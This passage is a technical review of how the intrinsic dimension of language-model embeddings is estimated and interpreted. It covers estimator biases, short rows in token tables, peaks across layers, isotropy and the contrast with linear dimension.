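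Di Noia and colleagues also tested ABIDE on 20,000 points from a noisy two-dimensional strip in 20 dimensions, where it estimated the dimension as 2.35. A test still rejected the model's assumptions (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷), although fixed neighbourhood sizes did far worse. They advise using such p-values only for comparison, because with large samples the test detects even small deviations from the assumptions.

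### Too few points in high dimensions

All these methods need close neighbours, which in high dimensions requires an enormous number of points. Halving the typical distance between neighbours takes 2^ID times as many points, or about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions and a million in twenty. With a realistic sample, the neighbourhoods are so large that the density is unlikely to be constant within them. The estimates then tend to be too low, and Denti and colleagues recommend treating them as lower bounds.

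Tests on artificial data show that estimates can fall far below the true dimension. In *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, Quemy (2026) applied TwoNN to groups of at most 800 points. Clouds with true dimensions of 5, 15, 40 and 80 gave estimates of 5, 14, 28 and 45. The error also reduced the ratio between the last two dimensions from 2 to 1.6. Domenichelli and colleagues used 15,000 points from a 100-dimensional Gaussian cloud and found that the Levina–Bickel estimate was far too low. Two other estimators were inaccurate mainly when the neighbourhoods were very small, with one too low and the other too high.

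Another option is to correct the estimate using artificial data of known dimension. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) averages −log(log(r_k/r_j)) over all points, where j and k are two neighbour ranks. For large samples, this average increases linearly with the logarithm of the dimension. The method learns the slope and intercept for each sample size. Levina and Bickel had objected to an earlier correction of this kind because the error depends on how the data are distributed as well as on the sample size. Learning new constants for each sample size does not account for the distribution.

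### Duplicates and mixed surfaces

If two points are identical, r₁ is zero and the ratio is undefined. Near-duplicates are more dangerous because the formula still produces an estimate. Adding a sixth point with a ratio of 100 to the five-point example lowers the estimate from 9.7 to 1.2. Adding a tie instead, where r₁ and r₂ are equal, raises the estimate to 11.6 because it adds one to N and nothing to the sum.

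Duplicates are common in contextual embeddings from decoders, because two texts that begin with the same words have identical vectors for those words. *Less is More* removes duplicates before sampling. Facco and colleagues' rule of discarding the largest ratios would also remove near-duplicates, provided they make up less than a tenth of the data.

When points from different surfaces are pooled, the estimate may not match the dimension of any of them. For example, if half the points lie on a two-dimensional surface and half on a 20-dimensional one, far enough apart that every point's neighbours are on its own surface, the average logarithm is (1/2 + 1/20) / 2 = 0.275, and TwoNN gives 1/0.275, or about 3.6. This is the harmonic mean of the two dimensions, so it is closer to the lower one. If the surfaces touch or overlap, a single point can have neighbours on both, and the formula no longer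 has a simple interpretation.

### Short vectors in token tables

A small group of unusual points can also distort the estimate for all the others. This happened in two 2025 studies of static embedding tables, whose results Quemy re-examined. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang) estimated a dimension for each token in GPT-2's table from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with the radius. The median was 389, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 2 to 531. A single smooth, connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, so the paper rejected the hypothesis that the table forms one. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki) used the Levina–Bickel estimator and found that the dimension of Pythia's table rose with model size, reaching 122 in the 12-billion-parameter model.

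Quemy traces both results largely to rows that are much shorter than the rest and therefore lie near the origin. Suppose most rows have length 1 and point in unrelated directions. In a high-dimensional space, two such rows are nearly perpendicular, so they are about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, while a very short row is only about 1 away from each of them. An ordinary token's two nearest neighbours are therefore both short rows, at almost the same distance. If the short rows have lengths 0.10 and 0.12 and are perpendicular to the token, the distances are 1.0050 and 1.0072. Their ratio is about 1.002, which gives a dimension estimate of about 460 for that token, regardless of how the ordinary rows are arranged.

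Quemy tested this by removing the shortest tenth of the rows and repeating the estimates. A separate test kept every row but rescaled each to length 1, so no row was near the origin.

| Pythia model | Levina–Bickel, all rows | Without shortest tenth | All rows rescaled | TwoNN, all rows | Without shortest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 27 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 8.8 |
| 410M | 25 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 14 | 8.4 |
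| 1.4B | 32 | 9.9 | 10 | 15 | 8.8 |
| 2.8B | 34 | 10 | 10 | 16 | 9.3 |
| 6.9B | 78 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 12 |
| 12B | 122 | 17 | 17 | 46 | 14 |

Removing a random tenth of the rows, rather than the short ones, raised the Levina–Bickel estimate slightly in the smallest model, from 27 to 29. Returning a random quarter of the removed short rows to that model's table raised the estimate from 10 to 26. The short rows therefore account for most of the original estimates, and a few hundred of them are enough to produce this effect.

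After the correction, the estimated dimension stays at about 10 for models up to 2.8 billion parameters, but is 15 and 17 for the two largest. The correction reduces the increase between the smallest and largest models from a factor of 4.5 to a factor of 1.7, and rescaling the rows gives much the same result. Quemy concludes that the dimension no longer grows with model size, but some real growth may remain.

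The correction is less precise for some other models. In Qwen 3.8-27B, removing the short rows lowered the Levina–Bickel estimate from 754 to 74, while rescaling them lowered it to 34. In GLM-4.7, removal lowered the estimate from 71 to 18, but rescaling raised it to 90. Quemy attributes this to 485 near-zero rows that share one direction, so rescaling puts them all at nearly the same point. Nearby tokens then have five neighbours at almost equal distances. Quemy says this lowers the estimate, but equal distances raise it, which fits the value of 90.

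It isn't clear why tables have short rows. Some belong to tokens that never occurred in training or to unused slots at the end of the table. But in the two smallest Pythia models, the removed rows had moved as far from their starting values as the others. In Quemy's comparison, the three models with tied input and output tables had no group of very short rows. Quemy suggests that tying helps because every row changes at every training step, whereas a separate input row changes only when its token occurs.

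### What remains of the manifold rejection

Quemy ran Robinson and colleagues' test on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens. At a small radius, removing the shortest tenth of the rows lowered the median dimension from 507 to 41, and the share of tokens with a dimension above 300 fell from 82% to zero. At a large radius, the median changed only from 46 to 57, because the more distant neighbours were not short rows.

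The Levina–Bickel estimate for GPT-2's whole table was only 15, and removing the short rows lowered it to 13. The median can still be in the hundreds because the pooled estimate is a harmonic mean. For example, if a quarter of the tokens had a dimension of 4 and the rest had 500, the median would be 500 but the harmonic mean would be about 16.

The test also formally rejected the manifold hypothesis at three of the 4,000 tokens before the correction and at two after it, and Quemy does not explain these rejections. A single genuine exception would show that the table is not one smooth manifold, so the correction removes the heavy tail as evidence but doesn't refute Robinson and colleagues' conclusion. However, two or three rejections in 4,000 tests are weak evidence unless the test is strict enough that chance alone would rarely produce that many.

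All these results concern static embedding tables, so the corrected values for Pythia are not evidence that its contextual embeddings have about ten dimensions. A static table has one vector per token, even for tokens that never appear in any text, whereas a sample of contextual embeddings contains only tokens that occur in the sampled text, usually with many vectors for each common word. To test whether short vectors also distort the estimates for contextual embeddings, researchers can again remove the shortest tenth of the vectors or rescale all the vectors to length 1.

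## What intrinsic dimension contextual embeddings have

Most estimates of the intrinsic dimension of contextual embeddings lie between about 5 and 40, for models whose vectors have 768 to 4,096 coordinates. Researchers often describe the dimension as "around ten", which is a reasonable order of magnitude. Studies disagree on the exact value, partly because they measure different sets of points.

### Estimates for different models

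*Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models* (Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni, 2023) puts the dimension of the manifolds that Cai and colleagues identified on the order of ten, and finds the same order of magnitude in OPT, a family of decoders from Meta. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies Transformers trained on proteins and images, with only preliminary tests on text.

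*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) measured the intrinsic dimension of embeddings in five decoders with about 7 billion parameters each. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) did so in 28 models, at the point where they answer a multiple-choice question.

| Study | Models | Coordinates (D) | One point is | Estimator | Layer | Estimate |
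|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | BERT and others | 768 in BERT | A token in context | Local | – | Order of 10 |
| Valeriani and colleagues | ESM-2 (proteins) | 480 to 2,560 | The average vector of a protein | TwoNN | Peak; later plateau | 20 to 32; 5 to 7 |
| Valeriani and colleagues | iGPT (images) | 512 in the smallest | The average vector of an image | TwoNN | Peak; later minimum | 25 to 32; 22 |
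| Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni | OPT, three sizes | 1,024 to 4,096 | The last token of a text | ESS | Highest of all layers | Mostly below 100 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Five decoders | 4,096 | The last token of a 20-word passage | GRIDE | All | Order of 10 |
| Joshi and colleagues | 28 models | 768 to 4,096 | The last token of a question | Levina–Bickel, TwoNN, GRIDE | All | 5 to 38 |
| *Latent Semantic Manifolds* | GPT-2, OPT and Pythia, six models | 768 to 2,048 | A token in context | – | Peak | 19 to 22 |
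| *Less is More* | RoBERTa-base | 768 | A token from a corpus | TwoNN among 128 neighbours | Last | Varies widely between tokens |

Expected simplex skewness (ESS) estimates intrinsic dimension from the angles between neighbouring points, as seen from the centre of their neighbourhood. Random directions are closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions, so the average sine of the angle between two of them rises from 0.64 in two dimensions to 0.79 in three and 0.95 in ten.

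### Ten as an order of magnitude

Several of these papers write the dimension as O(10). Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni use this for estimates that are below 100 apart from a few outliers, so it could mean 15 or 80. They report the highest value across layers as a cautious upper limit. However, nearest-neighbour estimates tend to be too low in high dimensions, so if the estimate is 30, the true dimension could be noticeably higher.

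The measured dimension also depends on the estimator. Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni tried 12 estimators. Three gave no sensible results, and the other nine could show different trends across layers for the same data. They prefer nearest-neighbour methods because these estimates best predicted a text's perplexity and how easily OPT adapted to it. This makes the estimates useful but doesn't show that they are correct.

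The evidence that the intrinsic dimension depends only weakly on model width is more consistent. OPT's estimates stayed in a similar range while the number of coordinates quadrupled. In the protein models, the width rose more than fivefold, but the peak rose only from about 20 to 32. Cheng and colleagues found that the peak also grew with model size across three sizes of Pythia, but not in proportion to the width. A percentage of the ambient dimension is therefore a poor summary. *Latent Semantic Manifolds* reports that the intrinsic dimension is 1% to 3% of the ambient dimension, but a constant value of 20 would produce almost the same range, since it is 2.6% of 768 and 1% of 2,048.

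These clouds of embeddings therefore have at most tens of local degrees of freedom. Whether the estimate is closer to 10 or 30 depends on the layer, the texts and the method.

### The rise and fall across layers

Cheng and colleagues took 50,000 passages from each of three corpora and estimated the intrinsic dimension of the vectors for each passage's last token, in batches of 10,000. They looked for a range of scales where the estimate was stable, and usually compared the distances to roughly the 32nd and 64th neighbours. Halving or doubling the scale made little difference.

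In four of the five models, the dimension began rising around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and reached a peak that was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second peak near the end, which was smaller than the first except in OLMo. Untrained models had no peak, and in Pythia the peak grew during training. The dimension stayed low in every layer for passages from a corpus whose words had been shuffled. The peak therefore depends on what the model has learned and on the text having some structure.

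Cheng and colleagues trained probes on each layer to find out what the model can do at the peak. As the dimension rose, accuracy fell on two tasks about the surface of a sentence, which were to identify its length and whether it contains a particular word. Three other tasks were to detect two swapped neighbouring words, two clauses in the wrong order, and a noun or verb replaced by a random one. Accuracy on these generally reached or came close to its maximum within the peak and then stayed fairly constant. Linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments showed the same pattern.

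Many properties change between the first and last layers, so two of them changing at a similar depth would be weak evidence that they are connected. OPT provides stronger evidence because its intrinsic dimension peaks about ten layers later than in the other models, and its loss of information about sentence length and its best scores on the grammatical tasks are delayed by a similar amount. Cheng and colleagues still leave the question of a causal link to future work, which could test it by restricting the dimension of a layer and observing the effect.

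Cheng and colleagues also compared neighbours between layers, using a score that is 0 if each point's nearest neighbour in one layer is also its nearest in the other, and about 1 if the two layers are unrelated. With 10,000 passages, a score of 0.1 means that the nearest neighbour in one layer ranks about 500th in the other on average. Neighbours at the peak poorly predicted neighbours in the input layer, which they interpret as a shift to more abstract information. A simpler reading is that the result may mainly show that passages ending in the same word are no longer close together, since the input vector of a passage's last token represents only that token. A more informative result is that different models, at their peaks, tended to give the same passages similar neighbours.

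Models whose peak began earlier also tended to predict the next word better. The rank correlation between the layer where the peak began and average surprisal, the model's prediction loss, was 0.65. Models with a higher peak tended to have lower surprisal too, but that correlation (−0.46) was not significant. Both correlations use 15 combinations of five models and three corpora, so they compare only five models.

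A language model's middle layers usually predict a listener's brain activity best. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) report that how well a layer predicts this activity corresponds closely to its intrinsic dimension. They also found that as training progressed, the model completed the first phase of processing, before intrinsic dimension peaks, in fewer layers.

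### Meaning at the peak or after it

Valeriani and colleagues instead found that, in protein and image models, information about protein families and image classes was clearest after the peak, where the dimension reaches a plateau or a minimum. In a preliminary test on Llama 2 70B, the sentiment of sentences was also clearest at the first minimum after a peak.

The two results may be compatible, because they rely on different tests. Valeriani and colleagues counted how many of a point's nearest neighbours have the same label. Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier, which can ignore irrelevant directions. Suppose a layer's embeddings separate positive from negative reviews along one direction but vary just as much along 30 others. A linear classifier can use the one direction, while distances mostly reflect the other 30. If later layers reduce the variation along those 30, neighbours will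 begin to share a label. A classifier could therefore detect sentiment at the peak, even if neighbours begin to share a label only after it.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may come from the difference in tests. Another possible reason is that Valeriani and colleagues averaged all the token vectors of an input. In a test on images, this averaging lowered the estimated dimension but did not change the overall shape of the profile.

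### Anisotropy and dimension during training

In decoders, the intrinsic dimension tends to peak in the middle layers, where Razzhigaev and colleagues also found the highest anisotropy, measured as the top component's share of the variance. Both can be true because stretching a cloud of points makes it anisotropic without changing its dimension. If a few extreme vectors cause the stretching, the distances between most neighbours stay the same.

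Razzhigaev and colleagues also tracked anisotropy and intrinsic dimension through the training of decoders from the Bloom, Pythia and TinyLlama families. Anisotropy grew and then levelled off. The intrinsic dimension, averaged over all layers, rose sharply at first and later declined. They interpret this rise and fall as an expansion followed by a compression into more compact concepts. The printed formula for their estimate leaves out a logarithm and would give an eighth of the true dimension. This is probably a misprint, and it would not change the trend.

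The later decline doesn't appear in every study. Cheng and colleagues found that the dimension of Pythia-6.9B rose in every layer until the end of training. They used the last-token vector of each passage, whereas Razzhigaev and colleagues used token vectors from Wikipedia text, so the two studies may describe different point clouds. In a protein model, Valeriani and colleagues found that the early peak formed first and continued to grow slightly, while the dimension of the later plateau fell. An average over layers can therefore decline even if the peak doesn't, but this wouldn't explain the rise Cheng and colleagues saw in every layer.

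### Isotropy cliffs

Isotropy can also collapse while the intrinsic dimension barely changes. Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropy Cliffs*, gave five models multiple-choice questions from four tests and analyzed the vector of the last token, from which the model predicts the answer letter. IsoScore peaked in the middle or later layers and then dropped sharply from one layer to the next. At the same layer, the vectors clustered by correct answer.

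For one of the tests, the table gives the accuracy of answers decoded directly from the layers before and after the drop. The last two columns give rank correlations, across tests and prompt formats, between the model's final accuracy and the change in each measure at the drop. A negative correlation for isotropy means a steeper drop goes with higher accuracy.

| Model | Layers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correlation, change in isotropy | Correlation, change in dimension |
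|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26 to 27 | 0.26 | 0.68 | −0.78 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23 to 24 | 0.33 | 0.96 | −0.90 | −0.09 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 to 15 | 0.29 | 0.71 | −0.92 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 to 17 | 0.47 | 0.89 | −0.82 | −0.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 to 19 | 0.58 | 0.78 | −0.92 | 0.40 |

Across all the models, the correlation with accuracy was −0.84 for the change in isotropy and 0.03 for the change in TwoNN's estimate.

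The earlier example of two isotropic clusters shows how this can happen. Moving the clusters apart lowers the IsoScore from 1 to 0.01, but each point's two nearest neighbours are still in its own cluster, at the same distances as before, so TwoNN gives the same estimate. Separating four answer letters can add variance between clusters in only three directions, so a model that separates them strongly will become anisotropic without losing any local degrees of freedom.

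The correlations with accuracy may partly reflect differences in how many answer choices the tests offer. More choices allow more clusters, which can spread the variance over more directions and make the drop less steep. More choices also make it harder to guess correctly.

Coskun and colleagues also intervened in the layer after the drop to keep isotropy high. The clusters became less distinct and accuracy fell significantly, so the researchers conclude that the drop is causally relevant. But restoring isotropy necessarily disturbs a few tight clusters, and losing the clusters could by itself explain the lower accuracy.

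Joshi and colleagues found that, in most of their models, intrinsic dimension peaked at about the layer where the model began to predict an answer with confidence. The peak tended to come earlier in larger models, and adding worked examples to the prompt made the rise and fall steeper. However, the peaks were clearest in the output of the feed-forward step, before the model adds it to the residual stream. The trends were more gradual in the residual stream itself, which is what Coskun and colleagues measured.

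### Texts, tokens and the tokens of one text

Even within the same layer of the same model, the intrinsic dimension of a set of embeddings can depend on whether they come from the last tokens of many texts, tokens across a corpus, or the tokens of a single text.

Suppose the token vectors of each text lie along a line, and the lines are parallel and scattered in 20 other directions. The tokens of one text then have dimension 1. If each text's last token lies at the end of its line, the last tokens of many texts have dimension 20. A sample with one random token per text has dimension 21. But a sample with thousands of tokens from each of a few texts gives an estimate of 1, because every token's nearest neighbours are on its own line.

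Tulchinskii and colleagues (2023) estimated the dimension of each text's token embeddings to distinguish human from machine writing. According to Razzhigaev and colleagues, machine-generated texts had a lower dimension than natural ones, whichever model had generated them. The estimator, persistent homology dimension, is based on the shortest network that connects all the points. The faster the network's total length grows as points are added, the higher the dimension. Quadrupling the number of points doubles the length if they are spread over a filled square, but leaves it about the same if they lie on a line.

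This finding concerns how much the tokens vary within a text, so it doesn't imply that machine-generated texts, each taken as a single point, would form a lower-dimensional cloud than human ones. Machine-generated texts may have a lower dimension because they are often easy for a language model to predict. *Intrinsic dimension of prompts in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that prompts whose tokens were harder to predict had a higher dimension in all four models it examined.

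The effect of shuffling words on dimension depends a lot on the design of the cloud. The same post reports that shuffling the tokens of a prompt raises the dimension of the prompt's token cloud. Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni used last tokens as points and also found a small rise when they shuffled the words within each text. But Cheng and colleagues, who used last tokens too, found a large fall in the middle layers.

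A plausible reason for the different results is that the two studies shuffled text differently. Shuffling within a text keeps its vocabulary, so a text about football still differs from one about chemistry. Cheng and colleagues shuffled the whole corpus before cutting it into passages, so each passage was a random mixture of words and passages no longer differed in subject. The studies also used different estimators and text lengths, and the earlier one reports only the highest value across layers. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

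### Fine-tuning

*Less is More* examined how fine-tuning a model on new text changes the intrinsic dimension of a corpus's token embeddings. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 10,000 examples from MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues, by having it fill in hidden words. They compared the original and fine-tuned models on texts not used for fine-tuning, drawn from three sources.

On other MultiWOZ dialogues, the average local dimension fell by 1.19 standard deviations, measured across tokens. If the estimates are roughly normally distributed, the average token in the tuned model has a lower dimension than about 88% of tokens in the original. On Reddit comments and Wikipedia articles, the average changed by only 0.08 and 0.1 standard deviations. Fine-tuning therefore lowered the dimension mainly for the kind of text the model was tuned on.

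A drop in dimension can also accompany better performance on unseen examples. In another experiment, the researchers trained a two-layer Transformer to add numbers modulo 197. It soon answered the training examples almost perfectly, but it learned to solve new ones much later, and only if it had trained on more than a fifth of all possible sums. In the runs where it succeeded, the average dimension of the training examples began to fall at about the time accuracy on new examples began to rise. The other runs showed no comparable fall. In a model trained to recognize emotions, the dimension fell at first, then rose again as the model overfitted.

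Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni found that collections of text with a lower intrinsic dimension in OPT-6.7B before tuning needed less training to adapt to (rank correlation 0.72) and had lower perplexity afterward (0.73). These collections also tended to have lower perplexity before tuning, so the dimension may add little information beyond the initial perplexity.

### Linguistic features of individual texts

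Domenichelli and colleagues estimated a dimension for each text from its 1,000 nearest neighbours among 15,000 reference texts. They described every text by 43 linguistic features, such as sentence length, the share of pronouns and the depth of the dependency tree, along with three measures of word frequency. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the dimension from these features. The table gives R², the share of the variation in dimension that the forest explained in texts held out from training. The last column is for a forest that used only 46 common words.

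| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer | Middle layer, common words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

The features predicted the dimension best in the middle layer, where the average dimension was also highest. Leaving out word frequency made almost no difference, but leaving out surface features such as text length lowered R² by about 0.02 to 0.03 in the middle layer and 0.04 to 0.06 in the early one. Surface properties mattered more in early layers, and the use of nouns, pronouns, subjects and verbs mattered more in later ones.

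Domenichelli and colleagues cut each text at the end of a sentence, so the last token is usually a full stop and most of the variation must come from the context. But a neighbourhood of 1,000 texts is a fifteenth of the reference set, and they caution that an estimate can be stable at this scale without being truly local.

They also conclude that the features contain information that perplexity lacks, because a forest with perplexity as its only input had an R² near zero or below. This comparison understates how well perplexity predicts dimension. In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the rank correlation between the two was 0.49, which corresponds to about 24% of the variation in ranks, yet the forest's R² was 0.006. A forest with a single input can easily fit noise in the training data, which would explain the low score. The full set of features still explains much more than 24% of the variation.

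Within a single model, texts that are harder to predict tend to have a higher dimension. The correlation between dimension and perplexity was 0.37 in Pythia's middle layer and 0.16 in Apertus's, and Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni found 0.51 across whole collections of text in OPT-6.7B. Cheng and colleagues reported a weak tendency for higher peaks in dimension to go with lower surprisal. This has the opposite sign because it also compares different models, and a better model may separate texts along more directions.

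## Whether an intrinsic dimension near ten agrees with the linear findings

Contextual embeddings can have about ten local degrees of freedom and still spread over hundreds or thousands of linear directions. The only general constraint is that a surface cannot have more degrees of freedom than a linear subspace containing it has dimensions.

### An isotropic curve and a stretched cloud

An earlier example of this was the curve

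(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos mt, sin mt)

with t running from 0 to 2π. It has one degree of freedom but is perfectly isotropic, because every coordinate has variance 1/2 and any two have covariance 0 if the points spread evenly over t. Increasing m adds linear dimensions but no degrees of freedom.

The curve fills so many dimensions by constantly turning. The squared distance between the points at t and t + s is

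2m + 1 − sin((m + ½)s) / sin(s/2)

With m = 384, which gives 768 coordinates, this distance grows steadily only until s reaches about 0.012, roughly a five-hundredth of the way round. Most pairs of points farther apart along the curve than that are about 28 units from each other. Among 10,000 random points, nearly every point has its two nearest neighbours well within that range of s, so TwoNN returns about 1. Among 20 points, hardly any would have neighbours that close, and the estimate would be far too high.

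The opposite case is a ten-dimensional Gaussian cloud with variance 100 along one axis and 1 along each of the other nine. Its points vary in all ten directions, so its intrinsic dimension is ten, although one direction accounts for most of the variance.

| Measure | Curve with m = 5 | Stretched Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 10 | 10 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 1 | 10 |
| IsoScore | 1 | 0.02 |
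| Participation ratio | 10 | 1.2 |
| Components for 99% of the variance | 10 | 9 |

Whether embeddings are isotropic therefore doesn't determine whether their intrinsic dimension is high or low. Some papers do treat the two as linked. Bernas and colleagues write that concentration along a few dominant directions effectively reduces the intrinsic dimension. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* supports its case for anisotropy with studies in which networks with a lower intrinsic dimension in their later layers performed better.

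The last row of the table also shows that the 99% count can be lower than the intrinsic dimension, because the discarded 1% of the variance can include a whole direction. The inequality holds only for a subspace that contains the entire cloud.

### Both dimensions as models get wider

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, measured the intrinsic and linear dimensions of the same vectors. (This is not the Lee group that counted components in static embedding tables.) They used seven Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each vector came from the last token of one sentence. They estimated the intrinsic dimension with TwoNN and counted the principal components needed for 99% of the variance, averaging over five samples of 10,000 sentences.

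Most of the sentences came from a 17-word template that begins "The [quality] [nationality] [job] [action] the [size] [texture] [colour] [animal]". Each slot had its own list of 50 words. To make the sentences less varied without changing how often each word occurred, the researchers tied neighbouring slots. With three slots tied, for example, the template could produce "strong Thai doctor" and "calm French teacher" but not "strong French doctor". By their count, a sentence has 12 independent choices when no slots are tied and three when the slots are tied in fours, although the printed template has 13 slots. They repeated the measurements on 17-word passages from the Pile, Pythia's training data.

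The intrinsic dimension was on the order of ten and the linear dimension on the order of a thousand. The table shows how much each dimension changes for every 1,000 extra coordinates, based on straight lines fitted across the seven Pythia models.

| Text | Change in linear dimension | Change in intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Template, no slots tied | 460 | 2.3 |
| Template, slots tied in fours | 357 | −0.3 |
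| No slots tied, words shuffled | 624 | 1.1 |
| Slots tied in fours, words shuffled | 611 | 0.9 |
| The Pile | 812 | 1.7 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the linear dimension grows in proportion to the model's width, while the intrinsic dimension is largely unaffected by it. The two do grow at very different rates, but the intrinsic dimension may not be constant. On the Pile, its growth with width was highly statistically significant, and at that rate a model 4,000 coordinates wider would add about seven to an estimate of order ten. On unshuffled template sentences the growth was not significant, but with only seven models, this is weak evidence of no growth.

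The larger models must represent how the template's words combine, because the number of words alone can't account for the high linear dimension. If each slot added a fixed vector for its word, 13 slots with 50 words each could span at most 13 × 49 = 637 directions. The fitted line for untied slots rises by more than that, about 1,400 components, between widths of 1,024 and 4,096.

The intrinsic dimension doesn't equal the number of independent choices either. Lee and colleagues suggest that capable models recover the degrees of freedom of their inputs, and the estimates rise with the number of choices. But the estimates for the most and least varied template sentences differ by about 25, while the number of choices differs by only nine. This is less surprising if a choice among 50 words can count as more than one degree of freedom, because the vectors of 50 unrelated words can spread in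 up to 49 directions.

### Form, meaning and the last word

When Lee and colleagues shuffled the words within each template sentence, the intrinsic dimension fell and the linear dimension generally rose. They propose that the linear dimension reflects the form of the text (the variety of its word sequences), while the intrinsic dimension reflects how meaning is composed.

The measure of variety of form was each dataset's size after compression with gzip, which shortens files by exploiting repetition. In seven of the nine models, the rank correlation between compressed size and linear dimension was 0.86 or higher. The exceptions were Pythia-70M (0.47) and Pythia-160M (−0.50). For the intrinsic dimension, the correlations with compressed size were between −0.36 and 0.05, and none was significant.

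The intrinsic dimension can depend on form even when its correlation with compressed size is near zero. Each correlation covers eight datasets: four degrees of tying, each with and without shuffling. Within both the shuffled and unshuffled groups, datasets with more independent choices have a larger compressed size and a higher intrinsic dimension, although the intrinsic dimension varies less among the shuffled ones. But shuffling increases the compressed size and lowers the intrinsic dimension, so the two trends can cancel. If the intrinsic dimension always rose with compressed size within each group, but all four shuffled datasets had larger compressed sizes and lower intrinsic dimensions than the four unshuffled ones, the overall correlation would be −0.52.

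When Lee and colleagues pooled templates of all lengths, the intrinsic dimension correlated with compressed size at 0.5 to 0.6, and the linear dimension at 0.9 or higher. The linear dimension therefore follows the variety of form more closely, but the intrinsic dimension is also related to it.

Shuffling also changes the last word, which is the only word whose vector is measured. In the original template, the last word is one of 50 jobs, so each job ends about 200 of the 10,000 sentences. After shuffling, any of the 17 words can come last. Each content word ends only about 12 sentences, and almost a quarter of the sentences end in "the" or "then".

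Osman and colleagues tested the effect of this kind of change by varying the number of different final nouns from 1 to 10,000 while keeping the number of texts at 10,000. As long as a point's neighbours ended in the same noun, fewer texts per noun lowered the estimated intrinsic dimension. Their neighbourhoods contained 16 to 512 points, so applying the result to TwoNN, which uses two neighbours, is an extrapolation. If it holds there too, shuffling should lower the estimate somewhat even in a model whose embeddings don't reflect meaning. Shuffling should also raise the linear dimension, because the average vectors of 50 final words can differ in at most 49 directions, while those of about 650 can differ in up to 649.

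The changes during training are harder to attribute to the last word. In Pythia, the differences in intrinsic dimension among the shuffled datasets largely disappeared around step 1,000, shortly before scores on language tasks began to rise. The final words were the same at every step, so the models must have learned something that changed how they represent shuffled text. This could be the ability to combine words into meanings, as Lee and colleagues argue, or a different response to text unlike the training data. Shuffling every word except the last would remove the difference in final words but would not distinguish between these explanations.

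### A participation ratio below the intrinsic dimension

Lee and colleagues also calculated the participation ratio, which was lower than the TwoNN estimate for unshuffled text. They call this result nonsensical because it seems to violate the rule that the intrinsic dimension cannot exceed the linear one, and they don't interpret it. Cheng and Antonello likewise expected both of their linear measures, the 99% count and the participation ratio, to be at least as large as the intrinsic dimension.

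The result doesn't violate the rule, because the participation ratio counts dominant directions and is not the dimension of a subspace that contains the embeddings. The stretched Gaussian has a participation ratio of 1.2 and an intrinsic dimension of 10, while the curve's participation ratio is larger than its intrinsic dimension, so neither quantity limits the other. Lee and colleagues come close to this explanation when they note that the number of components indicated by the participation ratio held only 60% to 80% of the variance, too little to describe a subspace containing the surface.

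The 99% count is safer but has a milder form of the same problem. Lee and colleagues needed fewer than 50 of 768 components for shuffled text in the middle layers of Pythia-160M, because a few outlier coordinates held nearly all the variance. This made the count's correlation with compressed size negative for that model. Raising the cut-off to 99.9% reduced the effect.

Cheng and Antonello correlated the dimension of each layer with how well that layer predicts brain activity. In Pythia-6.9B, the correlation was 0.90 for the intrinsic dimension and 0.86 for the 99% count, but −0.05 for the participation ratio. In three OPT models, all three measures gave correlations of at least 0.82. Outliers may also explain the participation ratio's low correlation in Pythia-6.9B, but Cheng and Antonello did not test this.

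Outliers are not always large enough to have this effect. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the coordinate with the most variance held about 9% of the total on average and 17% at most. A coordinate with 17% of the variance caps the participation ratio at about 35, so it could not push the ratio below ten by itself.

### How anisotropy can affect the estimate

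Adding the same vector to every embedding does not change the Euclidean distances between them, so TwoNN, the Levina–Bickel estimator and GRIDE give the same result before and after centring. A shared offset can produce an average cosine near 1, but it affects these estimates only if the researcher measures distances by cosine or first rescales the vectors to length one. The narrow cone is therefore not evidence for or against a low intrinsic dimension.

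Uneven variance is different. It doesn't change the true dimension of a cloud, but it can greatly lower the estimate from a finite sample. Suppose a flat Gaussian cloud has 768 dimensions. Ten directions share 90% of the total variance T equally, and the other 758 share the remaining 10%. The true intrinsic dimension is 768. For 10,000 points, we can work out roughly what TwoNN would return:

1. The weak directions add about 0.2T to the squared distance between two points. Because there are so many of them, they add nearly the same amount for every pair.
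2. In the strong directions, a point's nearest neighbours are typically also about 0.2T away in squared distance.
3. The strong directions alone would give an estimate of about ten. The nearly constant contribution of the weak ones roughly halves the logarithm of the ratio r₂/r₁, which doubles the estimate to about 20.

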